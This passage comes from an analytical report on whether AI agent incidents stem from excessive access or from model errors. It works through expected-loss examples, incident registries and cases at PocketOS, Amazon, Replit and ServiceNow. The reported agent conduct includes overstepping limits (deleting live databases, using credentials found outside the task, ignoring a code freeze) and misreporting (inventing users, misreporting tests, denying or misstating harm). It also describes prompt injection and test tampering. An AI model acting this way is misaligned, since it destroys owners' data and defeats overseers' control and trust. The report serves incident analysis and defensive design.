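| Current model | $1,000,000 | $2,500 |
| Model ten times safer | $100,000 | $250 |

The copy saves more than the safer model, but this doesn't show that access causes most of the risk, because the saving from each change depends on whether the other has been made. Changing the model saves $900,000 if the agent uses the live database, but only $2,250 if it already uses the copy. Moving to the copy saves $997,500 with the current model and $99,750 with the safer one. The savings from making each change alone add up to $1,897,500, nearly twice the $1 million at stake, so the million can't be divided between the model and the connection. The reductions multiply, so a tenfold reduction and a 400-fold reduction together make a 4,000-fold reduction.

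The copy's advantage also depends entirely on the chosen numbers. A model 400 times safer would reduce the loss just as much. If each mistake on the copy cost $50,000, perhaps because rebuilding it held up a team for weeks, the copy would reduce the loss only fourfold and the safer model would be the better choice.

Banks estimate loan losses by multiplying the chance that a borrower defaults, the fraction of the debt the bank would then lose, and the amount owed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts this formula to AI agents, multiplying the chance of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts or money within reach. Severity falls if somebody can detect the harm in time and repair it. The chance of a harmful action grows with the number of steps the agent takes before anyone reviews its work. If the risk is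 0.4% per step, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 5% over 12 steps and 9% over 24. A deployer can therefore reduce both the chance of harm and the damage it does without changing the model.

In a bad year, however, a company can lose much more than the average. With the safer model and the live database, the company in the invented example can expect one destructive attempt every two years. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 39% chance of at least one in any given year. It loses $200,000 or more in a year with an attempt and nothing in other years. If the company could not survive a $200,000 loss, the average of $100,000 would understate its risk. With the copy, even twenty attempts in one year would cost only $10,000.

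Multiplying averages can also understate the loss, because the factors tend to rise together. An agent with access to the open web is more likely to meet planted instructions, as Stein points out, so a single new connection can raise both the chance of a harmful action and the damage it does. Nagaraj and Lee describe a similar effect during an attack, when the attacker induces harmful actions, suppresses the logs that would reveal them and looks for further permissions. In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the figure obtained by multiplying the separate averages. Attacks affected only 3% of episodes but made up 98% of the worst 1% of episodes. The problem is real, but these figures are a poor guide to its size because Nagaraj and Lee chose the settings for illustration. A deployer can partly avoid the problem by estimating the loss separately for ordinary work and for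 work under attack, then adding the two.

### What "matters more" can mean

Most of Illumio's respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat, but they could have meant different things. Limiting access might prevent more loss than trying to predict threats, or prevent it at lower cost or with more certainty. It might also simply be what a deployer is able to do. An organisation can accept one of these claims and reject another.

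How much loss a restriction can prevent depends on the task. An agent that tests code can often work on a copy of the system, so a 400-fold reduction in loss is at least conceivable. An agent that pays suppliers must be able to send real money, although the company can cap each payment and limit who can receive one. If those limits only halve the average loss, a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes would prevent more loss.

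Tighter containment limits both the damage an agent can do and what it can accomplish, as *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out. Suppose that in the invented example the copy is not enough for 2,500 of the 10,000 tasks, and employees have to finish those by hand at $60 each, which adds $150,000 a year. With the current model, the restriction is still well worth it, because the total cost falls from $1,000,000 to $152,500. With the safer model, live access costs $100,000 on average and the copy costs $150,250, so a company that cared only about averages would keep the live connection. A better model can therefore make wider access worthwhile, but a company that widens access loses some of the safety it gained from the better model.

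Restrictions can also create value. The same framework gives the example of Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in a sandbox (a sealed-off area). By limiting the damage the agent can do, the sandbox makes possible a fully automatic mode in which the user does not have to approve each step.

The strongest reason to put access first is probably certainty. A database that blocks deletions from a particular credential will block them whatever the model has read or misunderstood. An administrator can check this in minutes, while showing that a model is safe enough takes much longer. To be 95% confident that an agent attempts something destructive less than once in 20,000 tasks, a tester would need to observe about 60,000 representative tasks with no attempts. That is six years of work for the company in the example. A developer can run tests much faster, but test tasks may not resemble the company's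 own, and attackers change their methods once they learn what works.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that, within their model, no spending on detection or repair can make irreversible harm acceptable, so the only remedy is to make the action that causes it impossible. The proof assumes that review cannot catch the action before it happens. That assumption fits a system in which people read the logs afterwards, but not one in which the agent must wait for approval before it deletes anything, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend for critical records.

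An organisation can rely on a restriction only as far as it knows what the agent can reach, and agents sometimes exceed their intended access. Suppose somebody has left a live key in the copy's configuration file, and one destructive attempt in 20 reaches the live database. The expected loss with the copy is then $52,375 a year instead of $2,500. The safer model is now worth about $47,000 a year, compared with $2,250 when the separation was perfect. A company that isn't sure what its agent can reach therefore has good reason to pay for a better model as well as restricting access.

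The changes a deployer can make are not necessarily the ones that would help most. *Owner-Harm* (2026) defines an agent's owner as whoever deploys it, grants it access and answers for its actions. The owner can quickly revoke an access token but cannot retrain the model. Choosing a different model or writing clearer instructions gives the owner some influence over the model's side of the formula, but only within the limits of what developers offer.

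A developer is in nearly the opposite position, because an improvement to the model reaches every agent that runs on it. A fault in the model also reaches them all, and no single deployer can stop it from spreading to the others. The *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of model developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility and says that decisions about tool authorisation, among others, can contain or amplify an agent's weaknesses. Developers have an obvious interest in sharing the responsibility, but because the risk depends on both the model and its connections, they are right that neither developers nor deployers can do the other's part.

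## What do collections of incident reports show?

Using the expected-loss formula requires real figures for how often agents cause harm and how much, and public incident reports are an obvious source. Several groups published collections of these reports in 2026. Every collection includes many cases in which an agent caused harm without an attacker, although the share varies with the rules for including a case. It is much harder to tell whether the harm resulted from the agent's access or its model, because the reports rarely list the agent's permissions.

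### The Agent Incident Registry

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, legal records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged those that described the same event, leaving 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record needed a working link and a verbatim quotation that established the event. One person settled the labels and another checked them all, but the checker could see the existing labels, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would have agreed. The authors disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

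Harm counts as *realised* in the registry only if a real party suffered a consequence, and as *demonstrated* if a researcher only proved that an attack would work. Of the 487 records, 110 are attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, 92 are safety failures (which no adversary triggered), 199 are disclosed weaknesses, and 86 are research demonstrations. Harm was realised in 92 of the 110 attacks and 87 of the 92 safety failures, but in only five of the other 285 records.

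Many of the 92 safety failures have little to do with AI agents in the usual sense, because the registry also covers autonomous machines that do not use generative AI. The published counts imply that 44 involve such machines. In another ten, the AI system did not take the harmful action. In the remaining 38, a generative system acted, and 34 of these involved realised harm. The same kind of system caused realised harm in 44 attacks in the wild, so for these agents the registry contains somewhat more cases of harm from attacks than from accidents.

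### Attacks in demonstrations, accidents in practice

Wang and colleagues found a very different balance in the catalogue they built for their experiments. Their AI search agents ran six rounds of web searches and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another AI agent compared each report with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's post-mortem. It confirmed 168 incidents as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Two conflicted with their sources. One had a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

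Wang and colleagues then kept the incidents in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. They left out cases where the vendor's own infrastructure failed, where the agent's owner was malicious, or where reconstructing the incident would require training a model. This left 199 incidents. Two AI models from different developers read a summary of each report and chose the root cause that fitted best, and a third model settled most disagreements. The five root causes below cover most of the incidents.

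| Root cause | What the agent did | All 199 incidents | The 72 with harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Followed text from a web page, email, file or similar source, as in prompt injection | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or scope that a human process would require | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Pursued its goal by leaving its scope, tampering with tests or escaping a sandbox | 27 | 10 |
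| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, file path, recipient, account or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 | 7 |

Prompt injection is the most common cause of incidents overall, but it caused only 2 of the 72 that harmed somebody outside a test, and 62 of the 72 had no attacker. It leads the overall count because researchers demonstrated 89 attacks on shipped products, and 76 of these were prompt injections. The remaining 38 incidents came from vendors' evaluations of their own models and from threat reports.

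The incident reports don't show that prompt injection is nearly harmless. In the researchers' demonstrations it most often disclosed data, and a company may never notice that its data has been copied. Data loss, the most common harm in real incidents, is much harder to miss. Researchers also tend to tell vendors about a weakness before publishing it, so the vendors have a chance to fix it before criminals use it. Even so, a security team that planned only for the attacks in published demonstrations would neglect most of the harm that organisations have reported.

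The count of 62 incidents with no attacker looks fairly reliable as a description of the catalogue. The model that had settled the disagreements labelled the 72 incidents again without seeing the earlier labels, and in 66 cases its new label matched the earlier one on whether there was an attacker. Even if the other six had all been wrongly counted as having no attacker, 56 of the 72 would still have none.

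The registry probably has a larger share of attacks because of its rules for including events. If a criminal uses an agent to break into a company, Kumar and colleagues can include the event, while Wang and colleagues leave it out because the agent did what its owner wanted. Wang and colleagues also put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. An organisation worried about its own agents should probably give more weight to their count, while one worried about other people's agents would learn more from the registry.

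The root-cause labels are a poor measure of how often permissions were at fault. When a report listed several causes, the labellers chose the one closest to the agent's decision, and they could choose "unchecked authority" only when no other cause applied. If an agent deletes the live database instead of the test copy, the incident is labelled "wrong target", even if the agent should never have had access to the live database. The 21 cases of "unchecked authority" may well understate the number of permission failures.

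Adding the 23 wrong-target cases would give 44 of 72, but that could be too many. An agent that pays suppliers needs to be able to pay all of them, so when it pays the wrong one, the fault may lie in its judgement rather than its permissions. The ranking of the two labels is also unreliable, because they differ by only two cases and the model chose the same root cause for only 55 of the 72 incidents in the fresh labelling.

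### Complaints about coding agents

Many failures never reach the press, but users of coding agents often report them to the developer. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues from the public GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools. Votes by three language models narrowed these to 789 likely safety failures, of which human reviewers confirmed 547. The study covers harm that arises during ordinary work, not harm from attacks.

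Each of the 547 issues could receive several labels. In 221 issues the agent broke an explicit instruction, in 134 it destroyed data or code, and in 100 it got around an access restriction. In 86 it claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. The reviewers rated the severity of 326 issues as high or critical.

These results seem to suggest that the model is the main cause. Al Hasan and Biswas list seven contributing factors, and the most common, in 244 issues, is that the agent failed to give the user's instructions enough priority. But excessive permissions are not among the seven, so the study could not have found that they were the main cause. In one case, a coding agent set up a cloud database costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer found out six months later. Al Hasan and Biswas describe this as a lack of cost awareness in the agent. A spending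 limit on the cloud account would also have reduced the loss, so with a different list of factors they might have classified the case as a missing spending limit.

In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also scores incidents by the agent's behaviour. One score covers how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and the other covers what it did to conceal its actions. The scores are useful for tracking whether agents are becoming more deceptive, but they do not indicate whether narrower access would have prevented the harm.

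Al Hasan and Biswas tried to separate issues caused by the model from those caused by the software around it. They attributed nine of 15 sampled issues to the model and six to the surrounding software. Even a random sample this small would leave the model's true share anywhere between about 36% and 80%. The developer of a coding tool also usually writes much of the surrounding software, so issues attributed to that software don't necessarily reflect the deployer's choices about access.

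The severity ratings come closer to testing whether access matters, because they don't depend on how often people give agents each kind of task. About 65% of failures during bug fixing and 68% of those during setup and configuration were rated high or critical, while most failures in optimisation and documentation were less severe. This is consistent with the idea that a mistake does more harm when the agent is changing a working system. However, a coding agent often has the same permissions when it writes documentation as when it fixes a bug, so the difference may come from the task rather than the agent's access.

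Al Hasan and Biswas go too far when they write that letting an agent alter code significantly increases the likelihood of a safety breakdown. They have no count of the tasks that went well, and they acknowledge elsewhere that they cannot estimate how likely any type of task is to fail.

### Cyera's 188 cases

Security companies have also counted incidents. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the data-security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 records from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions, covering September 2023 to May 2026. They cleaned and sorted the records with a series of prompts to a Claude model, then reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 cases relevant to businesses, and in 188 of these an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

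The largest of their three categories is real-world damage, with 137 cases, including 65 in which an agent deleted data or code. Another 59 involve poor access control, evaded safeguards or agents that gained extra privileges, and 22 involve exposed data or secrets. The categories add up to 218, which matches neither the 188 nor the 344, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. Their examples also rely on a loose definition of damage by an agent. One is a customer-service chatbot at Sears Home Services whose records were in a publicly accessible database. Somebody had made a serious access mistake, but the records could leak without an agent doing anything.

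Cyera has a commercial interest in the findings of *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), which is part of a series on the problem that the company's product Agent Guardian is meant to address. This is a reason to treat the figure of 188 as rough, but not to dismiss the cases, many of which have public sources.

Halamish and Tokarev point out that if an agent gives itself an extra permission and nothing breaks, the organisation may quietly reverse the change or never notice it. A deleted database is more likely to come to light. Collections of incidents therefore probably contain too few access failures compared with destructive ones.

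The agreement between collections is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the collections draw on some of the same events. Kumar and colleagues include a case in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, as do Wang and colleagues. Halamish and Tokarev use complaints from the public GitHub page for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and so do Al Hasan and Biswas.

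### What the reports leave out

The registry has a field for the tools an agent could use, but it is "unknown" in all 487 records, and 390 records have no information about whether any control worked. Kumar and colleagues also had too little information about agents' privileges to analyse them. Most of the facts that would show whether access caused the harm are therefore missing.

Knowing the permissions of agents that caused harm would help only if somebody also knew how common those permissions were among agents that caused none. Suppose 900 of a company's 1,000 agents have excess permissions, and these do not affect the chance of an accident. If 20 agents have accidents in a year, about 18 of them will have excess permissions. This matters in practice because excess permissions appear to be very common.

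Successful controls rarely lead to public reports. If a database blocks a deletion, there is no outage for the company to explain or for journalists to cover. There may be many such cases, since more of EMA's respondents reported a near miss than a measurable effect. A collection of public incidents mostly contains cases where controls failed or did not exist, so nobody can use it to estimate how often controls succeed.

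Even a complete record of accidents could not show how much of the harm came from permissions and how much from errors. A wrongly deleted database usually involves both, so nobody can split the loss between them, just as nobody could split the invented company's $1 million.

Trends are also hard to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Agents may have become more accident-prone, or organisations may be using many more of them for more important work. Halamish and Tokarev link a jump in their own cases that began in December 2025 to the spread of coding agents. This is plausible, but testing it would require knowing how many tasks agents performed.

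The results also depend heavily on who publishes the reports. Of the registry's 336 records in which a generative system acted, 75 came from a single website, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Without them, the share with realised harm rises from 24% to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it is 40%.

### Why 8% and 54% do not show an effect of autonomy

In the same 336 records, harm was realised in 8% of the cases involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. The counts behind these percentages suggest that the difference has an explanation other than autonomy.

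| Records with realised harm | Assistant | Needs approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Disclosed weakness | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

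Disclosed weaknesses and demonstrations hardly ever involve realised harm, whichever type of system they concern. They make up 76 of the 83 records for assistants but only 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. Among attacks and safety failures alone, the share with realised harm is almost the same: six of seven cases for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous systems. The gap in the overall rate of realised harm, 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems, therefore comes mostly from how people discovered the events.

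Kumar and colleagues checked this another way, using the whole registry. They recalculated the shares as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of attacks, failures, disclosures and demonstrations, and got 42% for assistants, 41% for systems that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. These figures do not show that autonomy is safe either, because some of the groups contain only one or two records, and a share of reported events does not measure how often each type of system causes harm in use. For the same reason, the low figure for systems that need approval is not evidence that approval works.

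### What a report would need to record

To judge whether access contributed to the harm, an investigator needs to know which credential the agent used, everything it permitted, and what the task required. If a narrower credential would have allowed the task but blocked the harmful step, the organisation could have prevented the harm without changing the model. The investigator also needs to know whether the agent was working on a live system or a copy, which controls were in place and what each did, whether anyone approved the action, and how much the organisation recovered.

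To judge how the model contributed to an incident, investigators need its exact name and version, its instructions, and the conversation and tool results that came before the harmful step. Without these, they can't tell whether the agent ignored a warning or never received one. Wang and colleagues found that reports seldom include any of this. They also found that agents in their tests often omitted or denied the harm they had caused, so an agent's own explanation is a weak substitute.

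Organisations may have much of this information already. METR found no incident on its list in which an agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. Companies may be reluctant to publish their logs because they can contain customers' data and reveal weaknesses, but they could release only the relevant fields.

Better accident reports alone would not show how much of the risk comes from the model and how much from its access. Organisations would also have to publish totals for ordinary use, including how many tasks their agents performed, with which models and permissions, and how often a control stopped a harmful action. Researchers could then compare accident rates for similar tasks under broad and narrow permissions, and for different models with the same permissions. Organisations may give their best models the widest access, and researchers would have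 to allow for this because it could make a good model look dangerous or wide access look safe.

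## In the best-documented incidents, what failed, the access or the model?

The people or companies involved in a few incidents have published many of the facts that most reports leave out. The best documented are the loss of PocketOS's database in April 2026, an outage at Amazon in December 2025, and a deletion on the coding platform Replit in July 2025. Much less is known about a test at the software company ServiceNow, but it raises a problem the others don't. An agent with no access can't delete anything, so the useful question in each case is whether a narrower permission would have blocked the harmful step while still allowing the task.

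### PocketOS and the token for web domains

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to handle bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on 25 April, the day after the deletion. Crane writes that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent found that a credential did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. PocketOS rented its volumes from a hosting company, Railway. The agent looked for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request, and in nine seconds Railway's system deleted the live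 database and the backups stored in the same volume.

Crane says that PocketOS did not know the token could delete anything, and that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane on the sequence of events but writes that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be restricted to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

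Both seem partly right. The narrower tokens would have limited where the agent could act, but Abdelwahab does not describe one that would have limited it to managing domains, and no such token seems to have been available. A token for the staging environment alone would have made the deletion fail. But PocketOS probably needed the token for its live domains, and even one restricted to the live environment might have allowed the agent to delete the live volume.

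The model also made serious mistakes. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, it used a credential that nobody had given it for this task, and it apparently assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane's main evidence for that assumption is an explanation the agent wrote afterwards, which lists the rules it had broken and which Crane calls a confession. When Crane posted the story on the programmers' forum Hacker News as *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, several readers objected that a model asked for its reasons just produces a plausible account from the recorded conversation. Others replied that the record may include reasoning the model wrote down before acting, and that people invent reasons for their actions too. Either way, the request the agent sent is much better evidence than its explanation. The explanation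 also quotes a rule against destructive commands in *git*, a tool for managing versions of code. The rule did not mention deleting storage, though a careful agent would have been just as cautious about that.

Accounts differ on how much of the data was recovered. When Crane wrote the post, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers were reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, did this within an hour on the Sunday evening, but that a three-month gap remained. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway said the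 data had been restored. The reported gap probably comes from Crane's first post, so a full recovery seems more likely. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records "significant data loss", which shows how an early account can end up in the databases researchers use to count incidents.

The recovery depended on off-site copies that Railway keeps in case of a disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. PocketOS was fortunate that the agent deleted the whole volume rather than only data inside the database. Another customer, who had deleted data from inside a database, asked for the same kind of recovery in a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply was that the two situations were very different, because Railway's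 safeguards covered deletions of the storage itself.

Several changes to access would each have prevented most of the harm without hindering the staging task. PocketOS could have kept the token off any machine the agent used, or Railway could have offered a token that worked only for domains. Railway could also have delayed the deletion. Its dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older route the agent used had no delay. A reply on Railway's behalf in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms that the company has since added one. With a delay, PocketOS would still have had an outage, but could have undone the deletion immediately.

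Crane expected vendors to say that PocketOS should have used a better model, and pointed out that it was already paying for Anthropic's flagship. Buying one of the strongest models on sale was not enough to prevent the deletion, but a different model might still have stopped at the mismatched credential and asked what to do.

Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent that finds an old token can still send requests directly to Railway, as this one did.

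### Amazon's Kiro and the engineer's role

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on the outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to an AWS system in mid-December. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior employee said engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without human intervention, and that the resulting outages were small but entirely foreseeable.

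Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

These accounts are more compatible than they sound. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment, but been able to do so only because the engineer's role had overly broad permissions. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

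The clearest factual dispute is over a reported second outage. Amazon called the report "entirely false", and an AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, not within AWS. The newspaper may therefore be wrong about which division was affected, but this does not show that AI played no part. The scale of the December outage is also in dispute. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that the service went down across AWS's entire separate system in mainland China, which makes "one of 39 regions" a misleading measure. Amazon told CRN, a trade publication, that the outage affected one of its two regions there (CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

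If Amazon is right about the role, a narrower one would have prevented the deletion, but it might also have kept the agent from finishing its work. Repairing a live system sometimes means replacing part of it, and Amazon has not published what the engineer wanted done. A second person's approval might have been a better safeguard. Gizmodo reports that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but that Kiro was working with an engineer who had broader permissions, which may be why nobody else had to approve the deletion.

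After the outage, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The rule could require a colleague to review each grant of access or each change. Amazon's wording fits a review of grants better, but only a review of changes would have shown somebody the plan to delete the environment before Kiro carried it out.

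Either kind of review depends on a colleague having the time to do it properly. Quinn objects that Amazon has been laying off the people who would do the reviewing. As with permission prompts, a second approval could easily become a formality.

The published accounts reveal little about whether a different model would have helped. Amazon says the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or manual action. The role would indeed have let anyone using it delete the environment, but that doesn't explain why the agent chose to. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody has written it to, and an engineer might have looked for a smaller repair before taking down a live service.

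### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app on Replit, a platform where people describe the software they want and an agent writes it. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may make changes. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

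The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr writes that Replit's platform had no way to enforce one. The agent also worked directly on the live data, because the app used a single database for development and production. SaaStr accepts part of the blame for this, saying it had never occurred to the team that the two might share a database.

The destructive command may have looked ordinary. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces a message in which the agent names it as "npm run db:push". In projects of this kind, that command usually updates a database's structure to match the code. Developers run it routinely on test databases, where losing data matters little. A filter for the word "delete" would probably have missed it.

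Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted to "panicking" when its queries came back empty. This explanation deserves little weight, because the agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, and the rollback then worked. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature as covering database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation, which suggests that its claim about recovery was a guess rather than a deliberate lie.

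A separate development database would have prevented the loss while letting the agent continue building the app. Obeying the freeze would also have prevented it. The model's failure is clearer here than at PocketOS, because Lemkin had explicitly and repeatedly told the agent to stop. A separate database would have protected the data even if nobody had declared a freeze. But it would not have prevented the agent's other failures, which LatestLY reports included inventing 4,000 users and misreporting test results.

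Masad wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and within days Replit began separating development and live databases. Some users who knew about the problem had already set up a second database with an outside provider, but Replit's change protected even those who had never thought about it.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. However, changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the owner publishes the app. Replit warns the owner about changes that could remove data, offers a copy to test them on, and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the owner fails to confirm the rename, publishing deletes the column's data. An owner can also connect the app to a database that Replit does not manage, which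 the restriction may not protect. The risk is much smaller than in 2025, but it now depends partly on how carefully the owner reads the warnings.

### An HR agent that changes salaries

In September 2026, ServiceNow, whose software handles companies' internal requests, reportedly disclosed that somebody had persuaded an HR AI agent to change salaries in an internal test. This was a demonstration, and it harmed no one. The outcome alone does not show whether the permissions or the model was at fault, because that depends on the agent's job and who was talking to it.

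If the agent only answered questions about pay, it did not need to change salaries, and read-only access would have solved the problem. But an agent that processes pay rises has to be able to change salaries, so removing that permission would make it useless. A deployer could still limit the size of a change or require a manager to approve it in a separate system. The payroll system could also check whether the requester is allowed to change that salary. That check would stop an ordinary employee from using the agent's authority as the user of Hardy's compiler did.

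Despite these checks, a payroll manager authorised to change salaries might persuade the agent to make an improper change below the limit, which only the agent's judgement or a later audit would catch. For work like this, a better model could prevent harm that reasonable permissions would allow. The same problem arises with agents that make payments.

ServiceNow has a commercial reason to publicise such a test, because it sells controls over access and benefits when customers worry about what their agents can reach. Fortune (2026) reports ServiceNow's claim that a large US financial institution eliminated 96% of its dormant non-human identities, which are unused accounts belonging to programs rather than people. This commercial interest is not a reason to doubt that the test happened, but ServiceNow would gain more from blaming permissions than from blaming the model.

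### How interests shape the explanations

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost a live website and years of course data to Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent's tools could not distinguish real systems from duplicates to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and later wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. The incident resembles the one at PocketOS, for which Crane mainly blames the vendors rather than himself.

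| Who gives the account | What they mainly blame | What they have at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Crane, PocketOS | Railway's tokens and backups, Cursor's safeguards | Customers' trust and a possible legal claim |
| Abdelwahab, Railway | A token with too much access, an old route with no delay | Customers' trust and sales of its own tools for agents |
| Amazon | A misconfigured role | Sales of Kiro and other AI tools |
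| Employees who spoke to the Financial Times | Engineers letting an agent act without supervision | Unknown, since they are anonymous |
| Lemkin, SaaStr | A shared database, an agent that ignored instructions | An unfinished app and the judgement to use the tool |
| Masad, Replit | Development work that could reach live data | Sales of the platform and its agent |
| Grigorev | Over-reliance on the agent | Professional reputation |

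The most convincing parts of these accounts are the admissions that go against the speaker's own interest. Abdelwahab had reason to blame PocketOS for choosing the wrong token, but admitted that Railway's process encouraged the choice and that its older route lacked a delay. Tom's Hardware read this as accepting some of the blame. Crane has consulted lawyers, so the claims about Railway's faults need more checking than the admission that PocketOS left a powerful token in a file.

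Amazon's admission is harder to assess. AWS sells access controls as well as AI tools, so misconfiguring its own is embarrassing. But one badly configured role is easy to fix, whereas every Kiro customer would worry if the agent tended to delete live systems. So blaming the role probably damages Amazon less than blaming the agent would. Quinn argues that Amazon protected its product to the detriment of its engineers, noting that AWS does not normally publish rebuttals about routine outages.

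A similar dispute followed a month later, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. Nolan reports that an internal document originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that, according to CNBC, somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that the cause was "unrelated to AI". In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Bad advice from an AI tool seems related to AI, even if the engineer should have checked it and Amazon's systems should have limited the damage. The deleted reference shows that Amazon's own staff at first considered AI part of the problem, but it does not prove a cover-up, since early drafts of incident reports are often wrong.

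Anthropic and Cursor, the companies best placed to explain the agent's behaviour, are missing from the table because neither had commented publicly on PocketOS when The Deep Dive reported on the incident. Railway did publish a detailed account of its tokens, endpoints and backups. Much more is therefore known about the access than about the model, which could make access look like the more important cause even if it was not.

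### Why "user error" and "model error" can both be true

More than one party can make an error in the same incident. An engineer should not use a role that is broader than the job requires, and an agent should not delete a live environment if a smaller repair would do. If the Financial Times is right about the deletion and Amazon is right about the role, both the engineer and the agent may have made errors in the December outage. It would then be accurate to call the outage "user error" but wrong to add "not AI".

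In a hypothetical example, an agent with an overly broad role deletes a live environment in one of every 200 repairs, and engineers with the same role do so in one of every 2,000. Over 2,000 repairs, agents would cause ten outages and engineers would cause one. A narrower role would prevent all ten, and giving the work to engineers would prevent nine. A company could therefore truthfully blame the role for all ten outages, even though using an agent was also responsible for nine of them. Evidence that a permission was necessary for the harm does not count against the claim that the agent made the harm more likely.

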